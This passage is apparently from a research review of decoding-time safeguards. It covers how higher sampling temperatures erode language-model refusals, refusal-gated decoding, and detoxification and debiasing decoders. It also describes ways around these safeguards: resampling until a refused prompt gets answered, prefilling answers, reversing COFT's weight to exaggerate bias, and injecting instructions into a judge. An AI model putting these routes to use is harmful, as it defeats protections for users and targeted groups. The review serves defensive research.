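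### Refusals lost at high temperatures

The main experiment in *Refusal-Gated Decoding* tested seven open models from Alibaba, Google and Meta, with up to 27 billion parameters. It used 2,650 prompts from three public collections. A model should refuse 1,300 of them and answer the other 1,350, some of which sound harmful but are not.

Howard and colleagues ran every prompt with greedy decoding and recorded which ones each model refused. They then sampled ten answers per prompt at each of three temperatures. They used a vote among three classifiers to decide whether each answer was a refusal, and a separate check to identify gibberish.

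At temperature 2.0, sampling kept an average of 91.9% of the greedy refusals, ranging from 84.0% to 97.9% across models and collections. The losses look larger if a user can try several times. The table shows the share of refused prompts for which at least one of the ten answers was a coherent non-refusal.

| Model | Temperature 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.2% | 21.7% | 25.1% |
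| Qwen3.5-9B | 10.9% | 14.9% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 14.2% | 18.6% | 28.4% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 10.5% | 15.8% | 20.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 16.9% | 25.8% | 38.2% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6.8% | 10.1% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 5.9% | 15.6% |

Even at temperature 1.0, a common default, between 3% and 17% of refused prompts produced a non-refusal within ten tries. A provider that caps the temperature at 1 reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

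The risk was concentrated in some of the prompts. If every prompt had carried the 6.2% risk measured for Qwen2.5-7B at temperature 2.0, about 47% of them would have produced a non-refusal within ten tries, but only 25% did. Many prompts must have had almost no risk, while others produced non-refusals repeatedly.

For the Llama-3.1-8B result at temperature 2.0, the researchers switched to a newer truncation method that keeps the text coherent, because 99.97% of the model's answers were gibberish with its default truncation. Raising the temperature alone would have produced nonsense, which an abuser couldn't use.

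According to the labels in the three collections, 8% to 17% of the prompts that each model refused under greedy decoding were harmless, so losing those refusals was an improvement. The measure also includes only prompts refused under greedy decoding, so it misses new refusals. A model may refuse some prompts at a higher temperature that it answered under greedy decoding, which partly offsets the lost refusals.

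Across all 1,300 harmful prompts, the share refused fell by a net 1 to 9 percentage points from greedy decoding to temperature 2.0, depending on the model. Qwen3.8-27B had the largest drop, though some of its refusals were replaced by gibberish rather than help. In one collection of harmful prompts, Gemma-4-E2B refused slightly more at temperature 2.0 (85%) than under greedy decoding (83.5%).

A non-refusal can also be harmless, as when the model gives general advice instead of what the user wanted. The paper has limited data on how often this happens, from 31 prompts where the greedy answer began by offering to help and then declined. Of 310 answers sampled for these prompts at temperature 2.0, 104 were coherent non-refusals but only 31 were harmful.

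The classifiers probably missed some non-refusals. When three of the researchers labelled 50 answers, their majority view matched the classifiers' vote on 45. In the other five cases, the classifiers labelled the answer a refusal, but at least two of the three researchers did not.

### Why other studies found different effects

Results from tests at lower temperatures seem to conflict. In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) varied the sampling settings of two small reasoning models that DeepSeek derived from its R1 model. The answers became less safe as the temperature rose to 1.2, while changing top-p and top-k made little difference.

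Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, retrained a Llama model and a Mistral model on ordinary questions and answers, which weakened their refusals. They then compared the models' answers at temperatures 0 and 0.7. The Llama versions gave harmful answers more often at 0.7, and the Mistral versions showed no clear change.

Two benchmarks from 2024 had already reported different results. *S-EVAL* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that the Qwen and Llama 2 models of the time became less safe as temperature and top-p rose. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) repeated its test three times on 26 models and found the variation generally negligible. For six models, greedy decoding gave nearly the same results as temperature 0.7.

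*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) helps reconcile these findings because it measured both average compliance and the consistency of each decision. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters and ran each prompt five times at each of four temperatures.

| Study | Temperatures | Answers per prompt at each setting | What the study counted |
|---|---|---|---|
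| Howard and colleagues | Greedy, 1.0 to 2.0 | 10 when sampling | Greedy refusals that survived |
| Jiang and colleagues | Up to 1.2 | 5 | Safe answers, and prompts with five safe answers out of five |
| Fraser and colleagues | 0 and 0.7 | Usually 1 from each of five retrained copies | Harmful requests fulfilled |
| Yuan and colleagues | 0, 0.5 and 1 | 1 | Safe answers to prompts that were safe under greedy decoding |
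| Xie and colleagues | 0 and 0.7 | 1, or 3 in the repeat tests | Harmful requests fulfilled |
| Larsen | 0 to 1.0 | 5 | Changes of decision, and average compliance |

Much of the disagreement comes from the differences shown in the last column. Xie and colleagues report the share of 440 requests that a model fulfils. If 20 requests switch from refusal to compliance and another 20 switch the other way, that share stays the same. Yuan and colleagues kept only prompts that the model had handled safely under greedy decoding, so their score starts at 100% and can only fall, as with the refusals in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*.

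Both patterns appear in Larsen's data. The share of prompts whose five answers received different verdicts rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. Yet average compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that answers sampled at higher temperatures may have been too incoherent to help anyone, but the average could also have stayed low because some decisions switched from refusal to compliance while others switched from compliance to refusal.

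Some of those changes were minor. Larsen sorted answers into refusals, full compliance and hedged answers in between. Across all temperatures combined, 24.9% of prompts had answers in more than one category. Counting hedged answers as refusals cut this to 11.4%, and counting them as compliance cut it to 17.8%.

Counting a prompt as safe only if every sampled answer is safe can also make safety appear to decline when the average hasn't changed. Jiang and colleagues report that the share of prompts for which all five answers were safe fell from 30% to under 20% for one model. Suppose greedy decoding gives safe answers to half of the prompts. Its five answers to each prompt are identical, so half of the prompts pass this test. If sampling gives every prompt a 50% chance of a safe answer each time, the average is still 50%, but only 0.5^5, or about 3%, of the prompts pass. Jiang and colleagues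 also tracked the average and describe safety as declining overall, so the stricter measure probably exaggerates a real effect.

A single answer is less reliable at higher temperatures for the same reason. For Llama-3.1-8B, Larsen found that one greedy answer agreed with the majority of five answers for 98.7% of prompts, but agreement fell to 90.3% at temperature 1.0.

The range of temperatures tested matters because refusals don't fall evenly as temperature rises. In the largest of the three collections that Howard and colleagues used, Llama-3.1-8B kept 98.5% of its greedy refusals at temperature 1.0, 97.5% at 1.5 and 92.1% at 2.0. A test that stopped at 0.7, as in *SORRY-Bench*, would have found little loss.

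The range of settings tested may also explain the conflicting results on truncation. The lowest top-p setting in *S-EVAL* was 0, which is equivalent to greedy decoding, so its comparison included the change from no randomness to some. Yuan and colleagues found that raising k lowered safety at first and then made no further difference. They reason that once k is large enough to include both safe and unsafe openings, the extra tokens are too unlikely to matter. By that reasoning, any sweep that began with a fairly permissive setting would show little effect.

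Sampling settings also affect some models more than others, partly because some refuse more firmly to begin with. At its default settings, the smaller of the two models in *SafeChain* gave safe answers to only about 35% of direct harmful requests. When a model is nearly as likely to comply as to refuse, a small change in token probabilities can change its answer.

This doesn't settle why Llama and Mistral differed in the fine-tuning study. The effect in Llama was small, and the results from the five retrained copies overlapped. Fraser and colleagues note that a researcher who had trained only one copy might have reached the opposite conclusion.

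Stability also depends on the subject of the request. In Larsen's test of Llama-3.1-8B, requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. For 89% of them, fewer than 16 of 20 answers received the same verdict. This was true of 22% of hacking requests and none of the 15 prompts about self-harm. A benchmark with many borderline requests will therefore make a model look more sensitive to sampling than one full of clearly harmful ones.

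### Refusal-gated decoding

Howard and colleagues designed a decoder that offers the variety of a high temperature while preserving the model's refusals. Before sampling, it checks how the model would begin its answer under greedy decoding.

1. The program runs the prompt through the model and stores the intermediate results, so that it doesn't have to process the prompt twice.
2. It generates a greedy answer one token at a time and compares the text so far with a list of known refusal openings. "I" could still become "I cannot", so the program carries on. "Roses" matches nothing on the list.
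3. If the text stops matching, the program throws it away, returns to the original prompt and samples an answer at the temperature the operator chose.
4. If the text goes on matching, the program finishes the greedy answer and returns it as the refusal.

In the rhyme example, greedy decoding picks "Sorry", so the user gets the refusal at any temperature and on every try. For a request that the model would answer, the check usually ends within a few tokens. The program discards those tokens, so the check doesn't change the probabilities of the sampled answer.

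The list of openings combines phrases from an existing benchmark, phrases the researchers wrote, and 2 to 20 phrases they collected from each model's refusals. They added a collected phrase only if at least 98% of the training answers that began with it were refusals. This rules out openings such as "I can help", which some refusals share with ordinary answers.

At temperature 2.0, the gate raised the average share of refusals kept from 91.9% to 98.3%, and the share improved for every model in every collection. The share of refused prompts that yielded at least one non-refusal in ten tries fell to between 1.5% and 11.9%. On prompts that the models answered, the median delay grew by 2.2% to 4.3%. Generating a complete greedy answer before sampling protected refusals equally well but nearly doubled the time.

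The researchers also tried classifiers that send suspicious prompts to greedy decoding. These kept a similar share of refusals but were much less selective. In one collection, a classifier diverted up to 77% of the prompts that a model was willing to answer. The gate diverted at most 1.9% of such prompts from ordinary sampling. A variant that uses the model's internal activity, and skips the check when the outcome is clear, cut the delay to 0.5% or less.

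The gate detects only refusals that begin with wording on its list. It missed 715 of the 8,512 refusals the models gave under greedy decoding, mostly because the answer changed the subject, objected to the premise or declined in words that weren't on the list. When the gate misses a refusal, the program samples an answer, and the model usually refuses again. With Qwen2.5-7B at temperature 2.0, the gate missed 20% of refusals, but only 4.3% of the final outputs failed to refuse.

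The gate does not make a permissive model stricter either. In the largest collection, Llama-3.1-8B refused 74% of harmful prompts under greedy decoding and 76% with the gate at temperature 2.0. The gate also preserves mistaken refusals. The share of harmless prompts that models answered was 0.2 to 8.1 percentage points lower with the gate than with ordinary sampling. If greedy decoding refuses a harmless question, a user who asks it again will probably get the same refusal.

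Like other decoder-level safeguards, the gate works only if the host runs it. A company that serves a model to customers can run the gate and still let them choose the temperature. But if customers can also prefill the opening of an answer, they supply the words the gate would have checked.

### Hateful text and unequal treatment

A refusal rate doesn't measure how abusive the remaining answers are. To measure this, Fraser and colleagues used Perspective to score the answers that didn't refuse the hate-speech requests in *SORRY-Bench*. After retraining, the Mistral model's answers had an average toxicity of about 0.3, but some scored far higher. The Llama model also complied more often after retraining, but the average toxicity of its answers changed much less than Mistral's.

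Their examples show how far compliance and toxicity can diverge. Two models each "fulfilled" the same request for insults, but one answer scored 0.04 for toxicity and the other 0.90. A refusal that scolded the user for xenophobia scored 0.55, above the usual cut-off for toxic text. When Xie and colleagues used a Perspective score above 0.5 as a sign of compliance across their whole benchmark, its agreement with human judgement was close to chance. Most of their requests concerned other harms, such as fraud or bad medical advice, where a harmful answer can be polite.

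Fraser and colleagues scored toxicity only at temperature 0.7, so their results don't show whether a higher temperature makes hateful answers worse. The larger temperature tests include some hateful requests but combine them with many other subjects. Responses to copyright requests were unstable in Larsen's data, which suggests that an overall figure may not apply to each subject.

Much bias, however, appears in answers to requests that no model should refuse, such as a request for a job reference. The gate passes these requests to ordinary sampling without changing the model's probabilities, so it does not affect any bias in the answers.

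Refusal rates can also differ between groups, and greedy decoding can hide the difference. Suppose each refusal is a single draw, and a model refuses to mock people from Ashby with probability 0.98 and people from Milton with probability 0.90. Under greedy decoding, the model would refuse every time for both groups.

| Setting | Mocks people from Ashby | Mocks people from Milton |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 0% |
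| Temperature 1 | 2% | 10% |
| Temperature 2 | 12.5% | 25% |

An evaluator who used greedy decoding would conclude that the model protected both towns equally, and would find the gap only by sampling many answers.

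## Trials of debiasing and detoxification inside the decoder

A refusal gate doesn't change the wording of the answers it lets through, so a developer who wants fewer insults or stereotypes in those answers has to influence each choice of word. According to *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026), most methods for doing this lower the probability of tokens that are likely to lead to harmful text while trying to keep the writing fluent. A classifier, a pair of guide models or a second language model acting as a judge may provide the information about harm. Any of these can make mistakes that an attacker can try to exploit.

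### Early detoxification methods

PPLM ("plug and play language models"), a method from 2020, changes the network's hidden state, the internal numbers from which a model computes its logits. At each step, a classifier estimates how toxic the text is becoming. PPLM calculates which small changes to the hidden state would lower that estimate, applies them, and then computes the probabilities of the next token. The weights stay the same, but each token requires an extra calculation that runs backwards through the network. In a comparison by Xu and colleagues, PPLM made the large GPT-2 about 7.7 times slower.

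GeDi ("generative discriminator"), also from 2020, changes the token probabilities directly. Its extra model can predict the next word as if the text were civil or as if it were toxic. Bayes' rule turns the two predictions into the chance that the text will count as civil if the decoder adds word v. If both possibilities start out equally likely,

chance of civil text with v = P+(v) / (P+(v) + P−(v))

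With the guide probabilities from the new neighbour example, this chance is 0.70 for "helpful" (0.70 / 1.00) and 0.05 for "rude" (0.02 / 0.42). GeDi then favours words for which this chance is high. DExperts skips this conversion and multiplies by the ratio of the two predictions.

In 2021, Liu, Sap and colleagues compared the three methods on GPT-2 Large. They used 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, or 1,000 for PPLM because it is slow, and sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens per prompt.

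| Method | Chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 0.520 | 25.5 |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 32.6 |
| GPT-2 with extra training on mild web pages | 0.360 | 31.2 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.0 |
| DExperts with only the toxic guide | 0.191 | 52.0 |
| DExperts | 0.128 | 32.4 |

DExperts cut the chance of toxic text by three quarters but made the text moderately less fluent. It worked about as well on a small version of GPT-3, where the chance fell from 0.515 to 0.111. Even when its guides were trained on a sample with only about 650 toxic comments, which took three minutes on one processor, DExperts reduced toxicity about as much as GeDi did.

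Human raters saw a smaller difference. They compared pairs of continuations from 120 openings and judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse. This is partly because a single continuation of a harmless opening is usually non-toxic with either method.

### Guides trained on stereotypes

Less toxic text can still be biased. In *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization*, Yang, Yi and colleagues (2022) found that DExperts reduced toxicity more than the other methods they compared but increased social bias, as measured by regard.

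Yang and colleagues' own method, UDDIA, tries to reduce both bias and toxicity. Before choosing each word, it measures how much closer the model's predictions are to the vocabulary typical of one group than to that of another. If the gap exceeds a threshold, it adjusts a small set of the network's parameters until the gap closes. It adjusts the same kind of parameter to reduce toxicity, and if the finished text reads badly, it starts again and changes fewer layers. They report reductions in both. Because UDDIA edits the network during generation, it needs more access to the model than a method that only changes the output probabilities.

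In *Towards Resource Efficient and Interpretable Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Tong, Zemour and colleagues (2024) applied the DExperts formula to bias. They trained one small guide model on stereotyped sentences from Reddit and another on sentences that reverse the stereotypes. About 500 sentences of each kind were enough for gender or race, and training took around five minutes. The guides then steered a larger model from the same family, either GPT-2 Medium or Llama 3.2 3B.

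The researchers used four measures of bias. The stereotype score is the percentage of test sentences in which the model prefers a stereotyped word to its opposite, so 50 is ideal. Two others are the gaps between groups in regard and in toxicity. The last is the Hellinger distance between the next-word probabilities P and Q after two prompts that differ only in the group they mention:

distance = √( ½ × Σ (√P(v) − √Q(v))² )

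The distance is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 if they have no word in common. The table shows each measure before and after steering, with the gaps and distances multiplied by 100.

| Bias and model | Stereotype score | Regard gap | Toxicity gap | Next-word distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, GPT-2 | 65.6 to 63.1 | 2.0 to 1.5 | 0.23 to 0.18 | 13.5 to 13.0 |
| Gender, Llama | 67.3 to 62.4 | 1.6 to 1.1 | 0.15 to 0.24 | 19.4 to 25.8 |
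| Race, GPT-2 | 61.4 to 50.1 | 2.1 to 1.8 | 0.15 to 0.15 | 8.7 to 9.6 |
| Race, Llama | 63.9 to 51.4 | 1.6 to 0.8 | 0.03 to 0.08 | 10.0 to 28.3 |
| Religion, GPT-2 | 62.6 to 46.9 | 8.1 to 3.2 | 4.4 to 5.9 | 12.4 to 13.9 |
| Religion, Llama | 62.8 to 56.1 | 6.4 to 3.2 | 4.8 to 6.5 | 10.1 to 23.6 |

The stereotype score and the regard gap improved in all six rows. The next-word distance grew in five rows and the toxicity gap in four. Each result comes from a single run, so chance could explain the smaller changes, but it could not easily explain a next-word distance that nearly tripled. The guides may have pushed each group so far from its own stereotype that the two groups' probabilities ended up further apart.

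The training sentences caused a related problem. GPT-2 Small, for example, was about ten times as likely to predict "nurse" for a woman working in a hospital as for a man, and the guides shifted this ratio in the right direction. But the training data contrasted "the woman works as a nurse" with "the woman works as a doctor", which trains the guides to avoid "nurse". Tong and colleagues note that an ideal correction would rebalance the word between men and women without making it rarer overall.

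A developer who trains and tests the guides on the same collection can also overestimate their success, and learns little about how the model will write elsewhere. When the researchers trained the guides on StereoSet, the collection used to calculate the stereotype score, GPT-2 Small's score fell from 62.7 to 46.6. When they trained the guides on the Reddit sentences, it fell only to 58.1.

### A judge for every word

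Raheem (2026), in *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models*, used a language model as a judge instead of training guides. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, reads the text so far and a proposed word and returns two numbers between 0 and 1, one for fairness and one for fluency. The decoder combines them:

score = w × fairness + (1 − w) × fluency

Raheem set w to 0.6 for choosing words, which gives fairness slightly more weight. The judge works with words rather than logits, so the method can run on closed models that return only text.

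Raheem tried the judge in three schemes. In best-of-N, the model proposes eight words and the decoder keeps the one with the highest score. The sequential scheme starts from the model's first choice. If that word's fairness is below 0.8, the judge writes a short criticism, for instance that the word reinforces a stereotype about surgeons, and the model suggests a replacement. This can repeat up to five times. In the constitutional scheme, the model checks its own word against eight written principles, such as avoiding stereotypes about gender roles, and revises the word if it finds a violation.

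The main test used 100 English and 100 Urdu sentences, each with one word missing, written to prompt stereotypes about traits such as gender, disability and social class. The table gives the average fairness scores for English.

| Model | No debiasing | Best-of-N | Sequential | Constitutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.522 | 0.573 | 0.916 | 0.759 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.557 | 0.521 | 0.920 | 0.567 |
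| Gemma 3 4B | 0.527 | 0.511 | 0.865 | 0.675 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.532 | 0.510 | 0.883 | 0.653 |

The sequential scheme gained between 0.34 and 0.39 in English and between 0.25 and 0.30 in Urdu. Fluency scores also rose. Best-of-N made the three small models slightly worse in English. Raheem explains that small models generate nearly the same word eight times, which leaves the judge nothing to choose from. That would explain why the models didn't improve, but not why they got worse. The eight samples may have left out the model's original first choice, or the judge may have scored the same word inconsistently.

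These gains are probably overstated, because the judge that chose the words also graded the results. The sequential scheme replaces a word only when the judge scores the new one higher, so the judge's score can hardly fall. The beam search behind ToxiGen had the same weakness. The constitutional scheme has it too, because the published algorithm accepts a revision only if the judge gives it a higher score, although Raheem presents the scheme as an alternative that needs no judge. Raheem acknowledges that the study had no human raters and that the judge might be biased towards its own output when GPT-4o-mini also generated the text.

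A judge that scores one text at a time also can't detect a difference that appears only across many texts. In one example, a new lead surgeon enters an operating room and the nurses look to "him" or "her". The judge gave the text with "him" a fairness score of 0.30 and the versions with "her" a score of 1.00. Suppose a model would write "him" 60% of the time and "her" 40%. A decoder that always took the higher score would write "her" every time, which is more lopsided than the original split. Choosing "her" may be a reasonable way to counter a stereotype in a single story, but a company that wants balanced output over thousands of stories would need to measure how often each pronoun appears.

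Raheem also tested longer writing, using ten English openings with 20-word continuations. GPT-4o-mini's fairness score rose from 0.46 to about 0.65 under the sequential and constitutional schemes. The small models often became incoherent mid-sentence when choosing one word at a time. Llama's fluency score fell as low as 0.14 under best-of-N.

Most words, such as "the" or "walked", carry no stereotype, so judging all of them wastes time. Raheem therefore added a gate that asks the model whether a proposed word could reinforce a stereotype in its context. If the answer is no, the word goes straight into the text. Otherwise the debiasing scheme runs. The average number of times the model has to run per word is

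runs per word = 2 + f × c

where f is the share of words that the gate flags and c is the number of extra runs for a flagged word. GPT-4o-mini flagged 13% of words. With c = 3, as for best-of-N in this test, that gives 2.39 runs. Gemma 3 flagged 95% of words, which would give about 4.9 runs, more than the 3 that best-of-N takes with no gate at all.

The gate didn't always save work, even with GPT-4o-mini. Few words needed revision under the sequential scheme, so it averaged 2.23 calls per word to the model and judge combined without the gate, compared with 2.72 with it. Qwen flagged only 6.5% of words, and Raheem describes its gate as well calibrated, but a low rate can't establish that, because a gate that missed every stereotype could also have a low rate.

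### Comparing a prompt with a masked copy

A decoder can also check for bias by testing whether the model's next word depends on the group in the prompt. In *COFT*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) do this by running the model on two copies of the prompt. In the second copy, software replaces words that identify a group with neutral placeholders. It finds these words using either a list from the operator or an automatic recogniser of names and nationalities. The decoder adds each word it chooses to both copies, so they differ only in the replaced words. COFT stands for "Chain of Fair Thought", because the researchers wanted to reduce bias in both the model's answer and the reasoning it writes out beforehand.

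If P(v) is a word's probability after the original prompt and M(v) its probability after the masked one, COFT combines them as

new P(v) ∝ P(v)^(1−λ) × M(v)^λ

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. At 0 the decoder ignores the masked copy, and at 1 it uses only the masked copy. The same expression can be written as P(v) × (M(v) / P(v))^λ, which is the reweighting formula of DExperts with the masked copy as the wanted model and the original as the unwanted one.

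COFT then removes every word whose combined probability or masked probability is below a threshold. Suppose a model that is biased against Ashby continues the sentence "The new neighbour from Ashby was". In the second row below, the town's name is masked.

| Setting | "helpful" | "quiet" | "rude" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Masked prompt | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Combined with λ = 0.6 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
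| Combined, then a threshold of 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Combined with λ = −0.6 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.65 |

The last row is outside the range the researchers allow, but it follows from the formula. A negative λ exaggerates whatever the model associates with Ashby. Reversing DExperts would require its guide models, whereas reversing COFT takes only the model itself and a list of words to mask.

Fayyazi and colleagues tested COFT on six open models. With Llama 2 13B, the rate of biased decisions on a question-answering test fell from 0.27 to 0.14, compared with 0.20 for DExperts-style steering. The toxicity score on BOLD prompts fell from 0.123 to 0.079. Accuracy on school maths problems barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.5%, and text generation was about 10% slower. Fayyazi and colleagues report a 20% to 40% improvement over the closest rival on every data set. In their main results table, COFT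 did best on all the measures where lower is better, but the improvement on those measures was only 12% to 29%.

Masking can remove information that the answer needs, as when it hides "Jewish" in a question about a Jewish holiday. It can also leave clues. If the prompt mentions a nurse and the software masks only the pronoun, the model may still guess the nurse's gender from the job. COFT pulls the text towards the masked prediction, so any stereotype in that prediction remains.

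### What the guarantee means

COFT sets its threshold using conformal prediction, a statistical method that draws on past cases to decide how many candidates to keep. The procedure starts with a separate set of texts in which the correct next word is known.

1. Take the smaller of the correct word's combined and masked probabilities, and subtract it from 1. A high score means that at least one version of the prompt makes the word unlikely.
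2. Sort the n scores from low to high and take the one at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the cut-off. The operator chooses α, the acceptable rate of misses.
3. In use, keep every word whose score is at or below the cut-off.

With 99 known cases and α = 0.1, the cut-off is the 90th score. If a new case comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible positions, so it has at least a 90% chance of being within the cut-off. The correct next word is therefore guaranteed to be among the candidates at least 90% of the time, on average over many cases.

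The 90% guarantee covers whether the filter keeps the correct next word, not whether it removes biased words or makes answers fair. A filter that kept the whole vocabulary would meet it. If the calibration texts contain stereotypes, the guarantee even protects them, because they count as correct next words. "Correct" is also hard to define in open-ended writing, where many words could reasonably come next.

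Any protection against bias comes from requiring a word to be plausible both with and without the group's name. Fayyazi and colleagues derive a limit on how far the filtered probabilities can differ from the masked ones. But at the threshold of 0.06 in their worked examples, that limit is above 1, the largest difference possible, unless the two sets of probabilities were nearly identical before filtering. The measured reductions in bias are better evidence of protection than this limit.

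The guarantee also depends on several assumptions, mainly exchangeability, which means that the calibration cases and the new ones could swap places without changing the statistics. The temperature, top-k and top-p must be the same in calibration and in use, so an operator who lets customers change the temperature loses the guarantee, even if COFT still runs. The guarantee also does not apply when no word passes the filter and the decoder falls back on the most likely one, which happened at fewer than 1% of steps.

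Because the guarantee covers one step at a time, it weakens quickly over a longer text. The simplest bound on the chance that all T steps keep the correct word is

chance ≥ 1 − T × α

With α = 0.1, the bound reaches zero after ten tokens. Fayyazi and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose and suggest calibrating on whole texts when an operator needs a guarantee for the full answer.

They also give a version of the guarantee for prompts that differ from the calibration set. If no kind of prompt is more than ρ times as common in use as in calibration, the guaranteed rate is 1 − ρα. For prompts on new topics, they estimated ρ at 1.4, which gives 86%, and measured 87%. This is reassuring for ordinary changes in what users ask about, but it gives no protection against an attacker, who can make ρ infinite by sending only prompts of a kind that never appeared in calibration.

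### Hostile text in the prompt

In 2019, researchers found strings of near-nonsense that made GPT-2 write toxic text. Xu and colleagues later used these attack prompts to test two decoder-level methods, PPLM and their own "self-detoxification". In self-detoxification, the decoder uses a small toxic model to choose which of the most likely words to avoid. Xu and colleagues trained that model on about 130,000 texts that GPT-2 wrote after toxic openings, so they needed no outside collection of abuse. The table shows how many texts counted as toxic.

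| Prompts | GPT-2 alone | PPLM | Self-detoxification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten attack strings, 500 texts | 318 (63.6%) | 23 (4.6%) | 23 (4.6%) |
| Ordinary mentions of three ethnic groups, 150 texts | 15 (10%) | 10 (6.7%) | 6 (4%) |

Both methods removed most of the toxic text that the attacks had produced. The counts for GPT-2 and PPLM come from the original PPLM paper, not the round of testing behind the last column, but a drop from 318 to 23 is too large for that difference to explain.

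PPLM's success is surprising because it did little in other tests. It left the chance of toxic text almost unchanged in the DExperts comparison, and on the most toxic openings in RealToxicityPrompts it lowered the average score only from 49 to 46. The attack strings exploited quirks of an unprotected GPT-2, so even a small disturbance to the model's calculations might stop them from working. A toxic opening in normal English would be harder to counter because abuse is a natural way to continue it.

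Sun, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Expert-Guided Extinction of Toxic Tokens for Debiased Generation*, used 1,199 openings that lead many language models to toxic text. Their method, EXPOSED, compares the main model with a small model trained on hate speech. When the small model rates a token as more likely than the main model does, EXPOSED reduces that token's probability by a factor that shrinks exponentially with the difference. At the strongest setting, Llama 2's toxicity rate fell from 52.9% to 29.2%, while perplexity rose from 19.4 to 32.8. DExperts reached 41.7% with a perplexity of 24.9. More than half of the original toxicity on these openings therefore remained, even at the setting that made the text much less fluent.

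The trials differ in how hard they made the prompts.

| Trial | Prompts | Intended to draw out harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Liu, Sap and colleagues | 10,000 non-toxic web openings | No |
| Tong and colleagues | Wikipedia openings and short templates | No |
| Fayyazi and colleagues | Public tests of bias, and prompts in new styles or on new topics | To reveal bias, but not to defeat COFT |
| Raheem | 200 sentences with a blank and 10 openings | To invite stereotypes |
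| Sun, Shi and colleagues | 1,199 openings that many models continue with abuse | Yes |
| Xu and colleagues | Ten attack strings, among others | Yes, but against GPT-2 without a safeguard |

In all of these tests, the researchers ran the decoder themselves and left the safeguard on. The results therefore apply to a company that controls its own decoder and faces hostile users. The safeguard gives no protection against a host who removes it or reverses its sign. A determined user would also revise prompts after seeing how the safeguard responded, which the prompt writers in these tests didn't do.

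### Attackers who adapt

When a safeguard relies on a classifier or a judge, such a user can target that instead of the main model, by looking for harmful text that it accepts. Xu and colleagues made this argument against PPLM and GeDi, citing research in which small changes of wording caused text classifiers to make mistakes. Their own method has no separate classifier, but its toxic model also assigns low probability to some abusive text, which a user could look for.

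A user could also manipulate Raheem's judge by putting instructions to it in the prompt, which the judge reads along with the proposed word. In the sequential scheme, the judge also writes criticism that the main model acts on, so a misled judge could make the text worse. The gate adds another point of failure, because a word that it wrongly passes never reaches the judge.

Shen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Preconditioned Test-Time Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Debiasing in Narrative Generation*, also use a gate. They found that models with fixed debiasing often fail on unfamiliar prompts that strongly invite bias. Their method makes small updates to the model during use, but only when a risk score passes a threshold. This saves time on ordinary prompts, though a user who keeps the score just below the threshold avoids the correction.

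The best recent evidence on adaptive attacks comes from related problems. *RedVisor* (2026) describes a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. The researchers used an automated search to find text that would make the defence report no attack. With Llama 3 8B, one measure of how well the defence located the hidden instructions fell from 0.94 to 0.82, but the share of successful attacks rose only from 3% to 5%. The changes that fooled the detector apparently also made the instructions less effective.

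That result may not carry over to biased or toxic text, which only has to hurt its reader. A politely worded stereotype can do that and still score low on a toxicity classifier. An attacker can distort a hidden instruction only so far, because the model still has to be able to follow it.

*IF-GUIDE* (2025) tested toxicity directly, although its safeguard works through training rather than the decoder. An automated search looked for strings that, when added to a prompt, made a chosen toxic continuation more likely. With these strings, 39% to 43% of outputs were toxic for the original model and for one trained on human preferences in a standard way, compared with 22% for the model with the new training. The safeguard roughly halved the attack's success, a much smaller reduction than the drop from 63.6% to 4.6% against strings written for GPT-2 without a safeguard. The models and training differ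 too much for an exact comparison.

Hostile prompts can make a decoder-level method harmful. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) examined generated code that calls for software packages that don't exist. One method, DoLa, compares the predictions of a model's different layers to try to make its output more factual. On prompts meant to mislead the model, DoLa produced more invented packages than greedy decoding in 24 of 32 combinations of model and programming language. In the worst case, the rate rose from 38.6% to 94.1%. DoLa could not check whether a package existed, so it could strengthen a plausible error. A debiasing decoder that relies only on word probabilities could likewise favour a neutral-sounding but false claim about a group.

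An adaptive test of the methods in this section would let the attacker search for prompts while the safeguard is running. With DExperts and COFT, an attacker who has copies of the models could calculate how small changes to the prompt affect the final probabilities and use that to guide the search. Raheem's method is harder to attack in this way because the judge and the model exchange written text, so the attacker would have to try many prompts and keep the ones that work.

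Keeping the decoder's design secret would slow such an attacker down, but perhaps not by much. Wang, Xu and colleagues cite research in which an outsider with ordinary access to a hosted model worked out the type of decoder and its settings at low cost. They suggest that a watermark might make this harder, because it adds noise to the probabilities the outsider is trying to reconstruct.

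## Audits of what decoder-level detoxification does to minority dialects and identities

Most trials of detoxification report how much toxic text a method removes and how fluent the rest is on average, but an average can hide damage to one group's language. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found that methods meant to remove insults also made a model worse at harmless text that mentioned minorities or used a Black American dialect. (This is a different team from the Xu and colleagues who steered toxicity in both directions.)

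### The 2021 audit

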